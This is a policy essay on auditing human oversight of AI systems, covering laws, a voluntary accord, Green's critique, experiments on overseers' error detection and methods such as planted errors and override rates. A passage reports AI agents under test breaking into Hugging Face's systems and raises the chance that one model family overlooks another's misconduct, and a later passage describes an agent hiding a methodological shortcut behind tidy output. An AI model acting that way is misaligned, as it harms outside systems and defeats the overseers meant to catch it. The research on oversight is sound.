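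Voluntary audits are likely to attract the organisations that need them least. A hospital whose radiologists catch nearly every error would benefit from an outside assessment it could show to patients and insurers, but an office whose reviewers miss 70 per cent of errors would be paying someone to document its failure. The only compulsory audit among these applies to a few very large developers, whose overseers are a tiny fraction of the people assigned to check AI systems.

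### After a bad finding

An Illinois developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of its audit report within 30 days of receiving the report. The state gets only the redacted copy, even if it asks for more. But the law exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps in a lawsuit.

Only the attorney general can sue, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even the smallest company the law covers takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the company's own framework, but not ignoring the auditor's recommendations. Because the law leaves much of the framework's content to the developer, a company that promises less has less to fear from an audit.

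The publicity could still hurt companies that sell AI to banks and governments, because these companies would not want to explain why an auditor found "material deviations" from their safety commitments.

SB 813 attaches no penalty to a bad assessment. Its main legal effect is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that under an early draft, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, and an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have made good claims against certified systems harder to win. The legislature dropped the presumption, which removed most of the incentive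 to seek certification.

Under the Accord, problems are reported to the committee of the company's own board, which must see that the company fixes them. None of the four commitments requires the company to tell the public or a regulator. The Accord acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump has described the approach as corporate "self-policing". It adds that a federal task force, announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

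### The investigations of the Hugging Face breach

The best test so far of invited evaluators began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, published reports on 26 August alongside OpenAI's own, as Fortune reported that month.

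METR's report found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. That finding was unflattering to OpenAI, so an evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation can evidently still publish facts that embarrass the company. The two nonprofits also finished within about six weeks of the breach. A court case or a regulator's formal investigation would probably have taken much longer, and few public authorities employ people who could have done the work.

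*California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided for free. METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. If models in that family tend to overlook each other's misconduct, the investigation could have missed some of it.

Without the credits, METR would have had to find the money elsewhere or examine less of the evidence. Gifts of this size will be an early difficulty for California, which has to consider whether financial relationships affect a verification organisation's judgment. Banning such gifts would favour evaluators with rich donors. A public investigator could avoid the problem if its statute required the company to supply the computing power, since the investigator would not feel indebted for help the company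 was obliged to give.

METR also had no legal power over OpenAI. It couldn't order the company to preserve its records or hand over logs it wanted to withhold, and it couldn't make employees answer questions. If OpenAI had held something back, METR might never have found out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) was mainly about the agents. An observer would also have asked who was supposed to be watching them, how many agents each person was responsible for, and what those people did when the first alarms came.

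The Illinois law might not have helped much, even if it had been in force. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but most of the definition applies only to incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic damage. A break-in that hurt nobody would count only if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Making an invitation harder to withdraw

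Defenders of private evaluation can reply that better terms would fix these faults. Their best example is Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings the company agreed in advance to obey. Neither the Illinois law nor the Accord makes an auditor's findings binding or puts the auditor's funding outside the company's control.

An AI company could offer both. It could agree in advance that a named evaluator will receive all the logs after any serious incident, may interview the staff and may publish without the company's approval. It could also pay several years of the evaluator's costs into a separate fund. An agreement like this would have put METR in a much stronger position in July, although if the company had broken it, METR could still only have sued over a contract.

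Agreements with private auditors and invited evaluators work best for companies that journalists and governments are watching. A welfare office or a small lender gets less of that attention, so someone outside it has to order the audit.

A public authority would not have to employ all the auditors itself. From 2027, Illinois will charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering its law. An observer could charge operators a similar fee and use the proceeds to pay private auditors. The welfare office would still pay 50,000 euros for its audit, but the observer would choose the firm. At that price, annual audits of 4,000 organisations would cost 200 million euros a year. The observer's own staff could repeat a few audits to check the firms' work.

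## The view that human oversight is the wrong thing to audit

Spending 200 million euros a year on audits of human oversight makes sense only if human oversight can work. Public inspectors and private auditors would both tell organisations with poor oversight to improve it. Ben Green (2021), whose call for written justifications Laux took up, doubts that most of these organisations could. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he argues that people can't do what these policies ask of them, and that requiring them to try gives governments an excuse for using bad systems.

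If Green is right, an observer would certify a safeguard that doesn't work, and the certificate could do harm. A claimant who suspects nobody read her file would learn that the office's review had passed an official inspection, and a judge or journalist would have less reason to take up her complaint.

### Two flaws

Green surveyed 41 policies on the oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. Others stress that officials remain free to depart from the machine's advice. The rest require the human contribution to be meaningful, for instance by demanding that officials understand the system.

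Green thinks each approach offers little protection. An agency can satisfy the first kind of policy by having an official click a button. Freedom to depart from advice helps only if officials depart from it in the right cases, and the research he reviews suggests that they often don't. Policies that call for meaningful input rely on training or explanations to solve this problem, and he finds little evidence that either does.

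Green's other objection, a political one, is that human oversight policies let vendors and agencies "shirk accountability for algorithmic harms". Suppose a city council is debating a fraud detection system that is wrong about one flag in ten. A councillor calls this unacceptable, and the vendor replies that an official checks every flag. The system now looks safe to a council that might have rejected it, though nobody has shown that the officials catch any errors. If people are harmed, the vendor and the agency can both blame the official who missed the error.

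The political objection depends on the empirical one, because the vendor's answer would be good if officials caught nearly every error. Whether the view is right therefore depends largely on how well overseers perform.

### People and risk scores

Green's doubts come partly from experiments he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In the first, published in 2019, people recruited online read short profiles of criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Some also saw a risk assessment algorithm's score for each defendant. These participants still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own. The scores also pushed their estimates up for Black defendants and down for white ones. Gaube and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that human oversight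 can introduce biases of its own.

A second experiment, in 2021, had 2,140 participants and covered decisions as well as predictions. Some participants decided whether to release defendants before trial, and others decided on government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score made people give risk more weight in their decisions. In the pretrial cases, this shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent. In the loan cases, it reduced government aid by 8.3 per cent.

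The loan result is a problem for any audit that relies on the detection rate, because a score can be accurate and still make officials stingier than the law intends. The overseer then has no error to catch. An inspector would notice the change only by comparing these officials with others who decide without the score.

Both experiments used laypeople and simple statistical scores, so they are weak evidence about an experienced judge. But participants also had no backlog to clear. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises Green's comments to the Financial Times that the human overseers of systems such as Gmail's spam protection have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

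### A hundred experiments together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did a task separately and how well they did it together. In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after receiving the system's input, much as an overseer at a gate does.

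Vaccaro and colleagues express the differences as Hedges' g, which gives the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone did better than the AI | +0.46 |
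| The same, where the AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |

On average, people working with the AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was stronger alone. The last two rows matter most for oversight. In one set of experiments, which involved spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent, so adding people lowered accuracy. When the same researchers asked people to classify pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people alone scored 81 and the combination reached 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

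Two popular remedies, explaining the system's suggestions and showing how confident it was, made no significant difference to the combined results. This supports Green's scepticism about "meaningful" input, although the effects varied greatly between experiments and much of the variation remains unexplained.

The meta-analysis sets a demanding standard, however, because an overseer can be useful without reaching synergy, where the human and the system together outperform either one alone. Gaube and colleagues rank synergy as the highest of three levels of effective oversight. At the lowest, a human takes over when the system fails. At the next, she detects errors and decides whether to override them.

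The welfare office shows the difference. By the audit's final estimate, the office's reviewers caught 300 wrong flags, missed 600 and rejected 100 that were right. Had the office acted on every flag, 91 per cent of its decisions would have been correct. With the reviewers, 93 per cent were correct, so the oversight was slightly better than none even though it missed two thirds of the errors. But that would not have satisfied Green, because 600 people a month wrongly lost money under a system that the office defended by pointing to its reviewers.

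### What has been found with newer systems

The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of them tested systems much weaker than today's. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern has held, adding a human reviewer will lower accuracy more often now than it did then, but this is an extrapolation.

The more recent *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 36 people supervising an AI coding agent. Each participant completed six programming tasks, in which the agent wrote a function and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it contained a planted defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, a planted defect got past the checks, and participants could find it only by reading the code, thinking about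 the requirements or running their own tests. All participants were warned in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer's assurance that she has checked the work is therefore poor evidence that the work is right.

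Beginners in the programming language fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents didn't help, so an operator can't assume that heavy users make good overseers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This doesn't prove that more time would have raised the detection rate, because fixing a defect also takes time.

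Some of the results are more encouraging than Green's account suggests. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 per cent in the first half to 51 per cent in the second. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but people who never learn which errors they missed, like the reviewers in the welfare office, don't get this kind of help.

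The effect of a visible failure seems to have been short-lived. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it may well change in a larger study. If it holds, one correct answer is enough to make people relax, and overseers of good systems see thousands of them in a row.

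Because Dissanayake and colleagues planted the defects themselves, the result depends little on how capable the agent's model was. It does depend on the laboratory setting, where young adults wore gaze-tracking smart glasses and probably felt watched. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, argues that most research on oversight is either conceptual or relies on artificial checking tasks of this kind. The experiments give good reason to doubt overseers in general, but they don't replace the local tests that Laux asks for.

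### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent takes a goal in ordinary language, works out a plan and carries it out using other software. Overseeing an agent means checking a long series of actions as well as the result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, describes this oversight in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do ordinary research tasks.

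In one test, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average those figures across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with values inside the permitted range, and the researchers initially thought it had succeeded. When they checked its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speed happened to be close to the true average. A reviewer who checked only the output would have approved the work, and the same shortcut might have given badly wrong results with other flies.

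Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical either. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which five cooperating agents had to name the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a supervisor reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to get through the 7,230-word log. Asking an agent to explain what it did is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that its explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

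Their conditions for useful intervention (knowledge, observation and control) are close to those of Sterz and colleagues. The makers of the systems they observed concentrated on ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, and neglected the other conditions. Adding a prompt is easier than designing an account of the agent's work that a person can follow. Better agents don't necessarily help, because people become complacent when failures are rare.

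Passi and Singh expect agents always to need human oversight, but they think companies treat the user as the safety mechanism without giving her the means to be one. Their remedies are mostly duties for the makers of agents and the organisations that use them, such as giving overseers time, training and authority, and providing access to logs and independent review after an incident. An outside observer could enforce these duties, so their study supports Green's diagnosis better than his remedy. It examines a few cases from one laboratory closely, but doesn't show how often such failures happen.

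### The moral crumple zone

A weak safeguard is harder to tolerate when it harms the person who provides it, and Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that it often does. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish says, the nearest human may absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and those who built it.

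One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. After a clogged pipe led to a shutdown, a valve opened as intended but then stuck open, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. No instrument in the control room showed the cooling water level directly. Staff inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

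Newspapers blamed human error. The official inquiry recommended better control rooms, but it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. Elish doesn't deny that the staff made mistakes, but she objects that this account leaves out the designers who gave them misleading instruments and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe.

Her article opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver failed at her task, but Uber had assigned her to watch a car that drove itself almost all the time, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

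Green sees the same pattern in government. In 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after facial recognition software matched his photograph to a shoplifter's, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The detectives may have deserved the blame, but it drew attention away from the department's decision to use the software.

An observer could make this worse, since people easily hear "the oversight failed" as "the overseer failed". The observer in the welfare example avoided this by addressing its order to the office and withholding the reviewers' names. Whether punishing individual overseers ever improves their work is a separate question, but the experiments suggest that blame alone won't, because most people who missed a silent defect were confident there was nothing to find.

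### Justify, test, then vote

Green proposes to replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight as the main way of regulating government algorithms. Agencies could still use human review, but they could no longer assume that it works. They would have to complete a two-stage procedure before adopting a system.

In the first stage, the agency must justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision at all, and it must show with empirical evidence that its proposed oversight works. A welfare office would have to explain why it should select claimants for investigation because they statistically resemble past cases, and why the system is accurate enough to use on people who may have no savings. To test the oversight, the office might give its reviewers a few hundred old files, including some with known errors, under the same time limits as their ordinary work. If they caught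 only a third of the errors, the office would have to improve the arrangement and test it again, or do without the system.

In the second stage, the agency submits its justification to democratic review. The public can examine the reasons and test results, and the agency may not adopt the system without approval. A city council told that reviewers caught 33 per cent of errors would have a different debate from one told only that an official checks every flag.

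The order of the steps shifts the burden of proof. Under most oversight policies, the agency starts using the system, and anyone harmed must then show that the review failed. Green would require the agency to show in advance that the review works.

Green's procedure has weaknesses too. An agency that wants the system will probably design an easy test, and the public reviewers may not have the expertise to notice. A council might also approve a benefits system that treats an unpopular group harshly, since voters who don't claim benefits aren't harmed by it. And Green wrote about governments. A bank doesn't ask a parliament to approve its credit scoring, and no other body is an obvious choice to vote on it.

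### An observer that applies the test

Supporters of an observer can use much of Green's argument to support their own case. He shows that nobody should trust human oversight without evidence, and an observer could demand that evidence. It would check the agency's test before the system starts, repeat it if the cases looked too easy, and refuse permission to use the system if the overseers failed. This would solve the problem of agencies marking their own tests, and the same arrangement would also work for banks and hospitals.

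The observer could also repeat the test after launch, because overseers' skills can fade and a new version of the system may make different mistakes. Green's two stages don't guarantee a repeat test. If the detection rate fell too far, the observer could stop the system until the rate recovered. The observer's design already includes most of the powers needed for this, but the statute would also have to require approval before use.

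A test before launch would also show a system's full cost. If the welfare office had learned from such a test that decent oversight needed 17 reviewers instead of five, it could have decided before anyone lost a benefit whether to buy the system anyway or whether it was cheaper to investigate fewer claims without it.

Testing human oversight before launch answers the charge that an observer would certify a sham, provided the test can tell real oversight from the appearance of it. It also weakens the vendor's excuse that "an official checks every flag", because that claim would come with a measured result. Scapegoating becomes less of a problem, because a failed test counts against the arrangement instead of the person on duty when something goes wrong.

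Auditing human oversight doesn't answer whether the state should use the system at all. Even if the reviewers caught 95 per cent of the errors, people might still object to an office that ranks poor households by suspicion, and an inspector has no special authority to decide whether they are right. Green leaves this decision to democratic review, and the observer would have to do the same. It could give the council test results that councillors have reason to believe.

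The experiment with government loans raises a related difficulty. An observer that tests only whether reviewers catch errors would approve a system that makes officials less generous. Even if the observer also looked for that change, someone would have to decide how generous officials ought to be.

An authority that supervises human oversight would also have an interest in believing that such oversight can work. Its inspectors would spend their careers suggesting more staff, better screens and longer training. They might be slow to conclude that no arrangement would be adequate, particularly if the operator had just spent a year following their advice. Parliament could reduce this risk by requiring the observer to state in each report whether the system should run at all with people as its safeguard, and to publish how often it concluded that a system should not.

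### Systems that nobody can follow

For some systems the answer will usually be no. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that agents may act at superhuman speed and interact with other agents, and that even stopping them or undoing their work may be impossible once they have taken irreversible actions. Suppose the welfare office replaced its screening program with an agent that investigates 10,000 claims in one ten-hour night and takes 40 steps on each, or about eleven steps a second. If each claim's log took half an hour to read, reading them all would occupy 42 full-time reviewers for a month.

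Green's test doesn't work well here either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing an agent before use can't cover everything it might do, because its makers design it to handle unlisted situations on its own. Reviewing outputs also misses errors. The paper concludes that people must supervise agents while they run, which speed makes so difficult.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action an agent takes in a long chain. It recommends that people make decisions at fixed points, chosen according to the risk and reversibility of the action, review actions in batches, and use other AI systems to help with oversight. Organisations could relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

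Fixed points for human approval work well when the harm comes at one identifiable step. The office's agent could prepare each case and wait for a person before it stops a payment, and an observer could test that person as it tested the reviewers. Fixed points work less well if the agent writes to a claimant's employer or alters her records before that step. Relaxing the requirements as an agent makes fewer mistakes is also risky, because its overseers become less watchful as mistakes become rarer.

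If a second AI system monitors the first, the observer's inspectors would mostly test software. They would plant faults to see whether the monitoring system raises an alarm, then check whether anyone responds. Only the second check concerns a human overseer.

Green's objection holds when no person can follow the system or respond in time, as with the emergency brake in Baum and Laux's imaginary car. An inspector could find out whether the driver understands the brake's sensitivity setting. But questioning her about her attention would not show whether the car will stop, so someone has to test the brake itself.

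## Can an outsider tell whether oversight works?

The case for an observer depends on someone being able to test a person who reviews benefit claims, which is harder than testing a brake.

Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum expect methods for testing compliance with human oversight requirements to fall between two extremes, an inspector working through a checklist and researchers running an experiment to see whether overseers catch errors. They describe these methods in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 position paper that they later revised as *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*.

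### Checklists

A checklist turns the wording of Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick. Langer, Lazar and Baum give three examples: the overseer knows about the tendency to trust AI outputs too much, she has enough training to understand what the system can and can't do, and there is a stop button. Such a list costs little, treats all organisations alike and lets them prepare. Langer, Lazar and Baum expect some of the testing under the AI Act to resemble ordinary software auditing, for instance on documentation and cybersecurity, where an auditor can check whether a system meets a set threshold.

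This method works badly for human oversight. The welfare office could satisfy all three items within a week and still give its reviewers 3.6 minutes per flag. It would only need to show them a 20-minute video about automation bias, keep the attendance list and give the team leader a login that can switch the system off.

The office wouldn't have to lie about any of this. A less honest operator could also offer what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference. If the system returned every rejected flag to the queue, without telling reviewers, until one of them confirmed it, an inspector could still tick the box for "reviewers can reject the output".

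The item on automation bias has a further problem. The Act requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but awareness is hard to observe and may not help much. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, count enforcing this duty among its legal difficulties. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the instructions included a warning, so an auditor would have been right to record every participant as aware, yet participants missed most of the silent defects.

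A longer list would help somewhat. Langer, Lazar and Baum mention items on the skills an overseer needs and on how long she may work without a break, but note that such items could multiply endlessly. The most useful items contain numbers. A minimum time per case would expose the welfare office within minutes, but someone has to justify the number, as the panel in the invented audit learned when the judge sent back its 12-minute minimum. That would require watching how long people need to find errors, so even a good checklist depends on experiments.

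### Designed, in place and operating

Financial auditors faced a similar problem long before AI. When a company has a rule that two people must sign every large payment, the auditor checks whether the rule would stop fraud if people followed it, whether the company has put it into practice, and whether people followed it all year. Auditors call these a control's design, implementation and operating effectiveness. A legal commentary on Mondaq applies the distinction to human review of AI.

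| Question | What an inspector examines | The welfare office in the invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| Is the control well designed? | Instructions, staffing, screens, the power to reject | No. Reviewers have 3.6 minutes for a task that takes 12 |
| Is it in place? | Rosters, logins, one file followed from flag to decision | Partly. Five reviewers work there, but most have stopped opening the program that holds the evidence |
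| Does it operate? | A sample of decisions over several months | No. Reviewers miss most of the errors |

Checklists mostly cover design and presence. The commentary also lists eight elements that an organisation should be able to trace for each important control: trigger, actor, information, authority, timing, evidence, response and feedback. The welfare office does well on some of them. Each flag triggers a review, the office has named the reviewers, and the review happens before a payment stops. The office does badly on information, because the evidence is in another program, and on feedback, because reviewers rarely learn which confirmations were mistakes. Its reviewers have formal authority to reject a flag, but the commentary requires practical authority, and a reviewer who must clear several hundred items by the end of the day has little of it.

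An inspector can find all these faults without testing anyone, which is the best argument for starting with documents and interviews. But while a two-signature control has worked as intended once both people sign, a reviewer can read a file as required and still miss the error. An auditor could therefore find that the office carried out its review exactly as prescribed all year, even though most errors got through.

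Researchers at the 2025 seminar behind the definition used by Gaube and colleagues tried to list what an evaluation should measure. Their proposals, reported in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), included documentation, costs, and the overseers' knowledge, motivation and mental workload. They also included the AI system's performance with and without oversight, which comes closest to what a claimant would want to know.

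### Experiments with overseers

In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set period while someone records whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when they should and correct the outputs accurately. Langer, Lazar and Baum also suggest comparing arrangements, such as two ways of explaining the system's reasons. The welfare office could give half its reviewers a screen that shows the evidence next to the risk score and let the others keep the old screen.

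An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written before the EU adopted the AI Act, proposes that the Act require randomised controlled trials of human oversight as part of the assessment a high-risk system undergoes before sale. It argues that a system with biases that overseers can't prevent shouldn't be used in that form. It also reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

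A trial can show whether the system's flag sways reviewers, which counting missed errors can't. Some reviewers would see a claim with the flag, and others would see the same claim without it. If the reviewers who see the flag stop far more payments on valid claims, the flag is swaying them. If both groups do equally badly, the cause is more likely to be lack of time or skill. The trial would also reveal a shift like the one in Green and Chen's loan experiment, where a risk score made people less generous.

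The final Act doesn't require such trials. Requiring them before sale would also have left a gap, because the provider usually carries out the assessment and doesn't employ the people who will do the reviewing. A trial with 200 volunteers might prove that good oversight of the product is possible, but it would be weak evidence of how well five tired reviewers in a particular office would oversee it.

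The main drawback of tests is the work they require. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that tests need people trained in psychology or in the study of how humans use computers, that results from one setting may not apply to another, and that it is unclear how often to repeat a test when the system or the staff changes. In an invented example where a checklist takes an inspector eight hours and a test takes 100, checking 4,000 operators once a year would need 20 full-time inspectors with checklists or 250 with tests. The second figure is ten times the Commission's highest staffing estimate for a whole national authority.

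Langer, Lazar and Baum propose combining the methods, for example by adding a test when the checklist gives no clear result. That rule would not lead to a test at the welfare office, where every box on the checklist would be ticked. An observer should therefore choose at least some of its tests at random. It would need 45 inspectors to complete a checklist for all 4,000 operators and test one in ten.

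Operators can game tests too. An office that knows the date can assign its most careful people that day, and a provider that chooses the test errors can pick ones its screen displays well. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases, for example if the expert who wrote them always uses the same street names. These tricks take more effort than a 20-minute video, and an observer can prevent most of them by writing its own cases and keeping the date secret.

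### Why the override rate isn't enough

The cheapest evidence about how review operates is the log of what reviewers rejected. Suppose that, in a different month from the one in the invented audit, the welfare office's log shows 580 rejections among 10,000 flags, an override rate of 5.8 per cent. An inspector might take this as a sign that the reviewers are doing something. Three very different teams could have produced it:

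| | Wrong flags | Wrong flags caught | Right flags overturned | Override rate | Detection rate | Correct decisions without review | Correct decisions with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre team | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 5.8% | 40% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| Perfect team, better system | 580 | 580 | 0 | 5.8% | 100% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Team that rejects at random | 1,000 | 58 | 522 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 90.0% | 85.4% |

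A mediocre team catches 400 of the 1,000 wrong flags and overturns 180 of the 9,000 right ones. A perfect team works with a more accurate system and catches all 580 of its mistakes. A third team overturns flags at random without reading the files, which makes the decisions worse than the system's own. All three logs look the same, with 580 overturned flags in each.

The reason is visible in the arithmetic. Let w be the share of flags that are wrong, d the detection rate, and f the share of right flags that reviewers wrongly overturn. Then:

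override rate = w × d + (1 − w) × f

For the mediocre team this is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.058. The inspector knows only the result, and infinitely many combinations of the three unknowns would produce it.

The log becomes more useful if the inspector also knows what share of the system's flags are wrong. Reviewers can't have caught more errors than the flags they rejected, so the detection rate is at most the override rate divided by the share of wrong flags. If 10 per cent of flags are wrong and reviewers override 5.8 per cent, the detection rate can't exceed 58 per cent. If they had overridden only 1 per cent, they would have caught at most a tenth of the errors, and the inspector could call the oversight poor without opening a file. The inspector can therefore use a log to identify very bad oversight, but not to confirm that oversight is good. The inspector would also need a more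 reliable source for the error rate than the provider's sales material, because the system's accuracy may have declined since its last test.

### Planting known errors

To measure the detection rate, the observer needs cases whose right answer it knows. It can re-examine old files, as the experts did in the invented audit, or write files that contain an error and see which reviewers notice. Suppose the observer plants 100 fictional claims among a month's 10,000 flags, giving each reviewer 20. Each claim looks suspicious to the system, perhaps because the claimant reported her income under her married name, but a careful reading shows that it is in order. The extra files take up about 1 per cent of the reviewers' time.

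The reviewers reject 40 of the 100, which gives a detection rate of 40 per cent. Because another 100 files might have given a slightly different result, the observer should report a range as well. A standard formula, the Wilson score interval, gives the limits:

( d + z²/2n ± z × √( d(1 − d)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here d is the share of planted errors caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. About 95 of 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. With d = 0.4 and n = 100, the top of the fraction is 0.419 plus or minus 0.098 and the bottom is 1.038, so the interval runs from about 31 to 50 per cent. If the observer plants only 20 errors and the reviewers catch eight, the share is the same but the interval runs from about 22 to 61 per cent. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many files.

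The number of files the observer needs depends on what it wants to prove. If the law required reviewers to catch 70 per cent of errors, even the small test would show that the office fails, because the whole interval lies below 70. Proving that an office passes is harder. An office that catches 70 of 100 planted errors has an interval of about 60 to 78 per cent, so its true rate could well be below 70. It would have to catch about 80 before the lower limit rose above 70. The law would need to say whether an office passes when its interval includes 70.

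The same arithmetic makes the test a poor way to judge individuals. Each reviewer saw only 20 planted files. A reviewer whose true detection rate is 40 per cent will catch between four and 12 of them in about 96 of 100 such tests. An office that dismissed the reviewer who caught five and promoted the one who caught 11 could be acting on a difference due to chance.

Planted errors can also make a team look better than it is if nobody checks how it handles correct flags. A reviewer who rejects every flag catches all 100 planted errors. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people tell right cases from wrong ones and how readily they reject. Under its usual model, the mediocre team could raise its detection rate from 40 to 70 per cent just by rejecting whenever it was in doubt. It would then also overturn about 10 per cent of correct flags, or some 900 a month.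 The observer should therefore also check a sample of rejections or plant correct flags.

The hardest part is choosing test errors that resemble the real ones. Imagine that reviewers catch 90 per cent of errors visible on the first screen and 20 per cent of those that require opening the second program. If 70 per cent of the system's real errors require the second program, the true detection rate is 41 per cent. A test with equal numbers of each would show 55 per cent, and one with only visible errors would show 90. The formula can't correct for this, since it accounts only for chance variation. The observer would have to re-examine some real files to find out what kinds of errors the system makes, and then plant errors in the same proportions.

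### When reviewers know

AESIA recommends using a separate test environment for planted errors, but reviewers will know when they are in it. A reviewer who normally closes a file in 40 seconds may spend four minutes on one during the test.

When reviewers know they are being tested, a failed test is more informative than a passed one. If they miss most errors, they are unlikely to do better in their everyday work. If they catch 85 per cent, the observer learns that they can catch that many, but not whether they usually do.

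The observer can use the logs to compare the time reviewers spent per file during the test with the time they spent in the months before. If the two are close, the result probably reflects ordinary work. If reviewers took six times as long during the test, the result shows roughly what the office could achieve with six times the staff, which is useful to know but shouldn't appear in a certificate. Hiding planted files in live work avoids most of this problem. Reviewers will eventually hear about the practice and may then read more carefully all year, which would benefit claimants.

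### When errors are rare

The welfare office suits this kind of test because a tenth of its flags are wrong. If a system made only one mistake in 10,000 cases, re-examining 480 confirmed cases would almost certainly turn up no errors. That result would show only that reviewers probably miss fewer than about 60 errors per 10,000 cases, so the observer would learn nothing about whether they catch the one the system makes.

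Planting 100 errors a month would make errors a hundred times as common as usual. Reviewers who see an error every day stay more alert than reviewers who see one a month, so the test would change what it is supposed to measure. Planting only one error a month would still double the usual number. The observer would then need 20 months to collect 20 results, and the interval would still be about 40 points wide.

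Overseers who watch a system instead of approving each output are often in this position. Langer and colleagues report that the Dagstuhl seminar discussed a remote overseer who is responsible for a fleet of self-driving cars and does other work until a car calls for help. An observer could stage such calls and time the response. But it couldn't easily test the more dangerous case, in which a car misjudges the situation and doesn't call. For rare and serious errors, the observer would have to rely on simulators, on records of near misses and on whether the design gives people a realistic chance of catching the error. It should be open about how much weaker this evidence is than a staged test.

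### When nobody agrees on the right answer

Planting errors works as a test only if everyone agrees on the correct answer. That is fairly easy when the question is whether a claimant reported some income. It is much harder in one of the worked examples by Gaube and colleagues, where an AI system scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 based on a recorded job interview. The company could measure fit by how well people later do the job, but it never learns how well rejected applicants would have done, so an observer can't say which low scores the hiring manager should have overridden.

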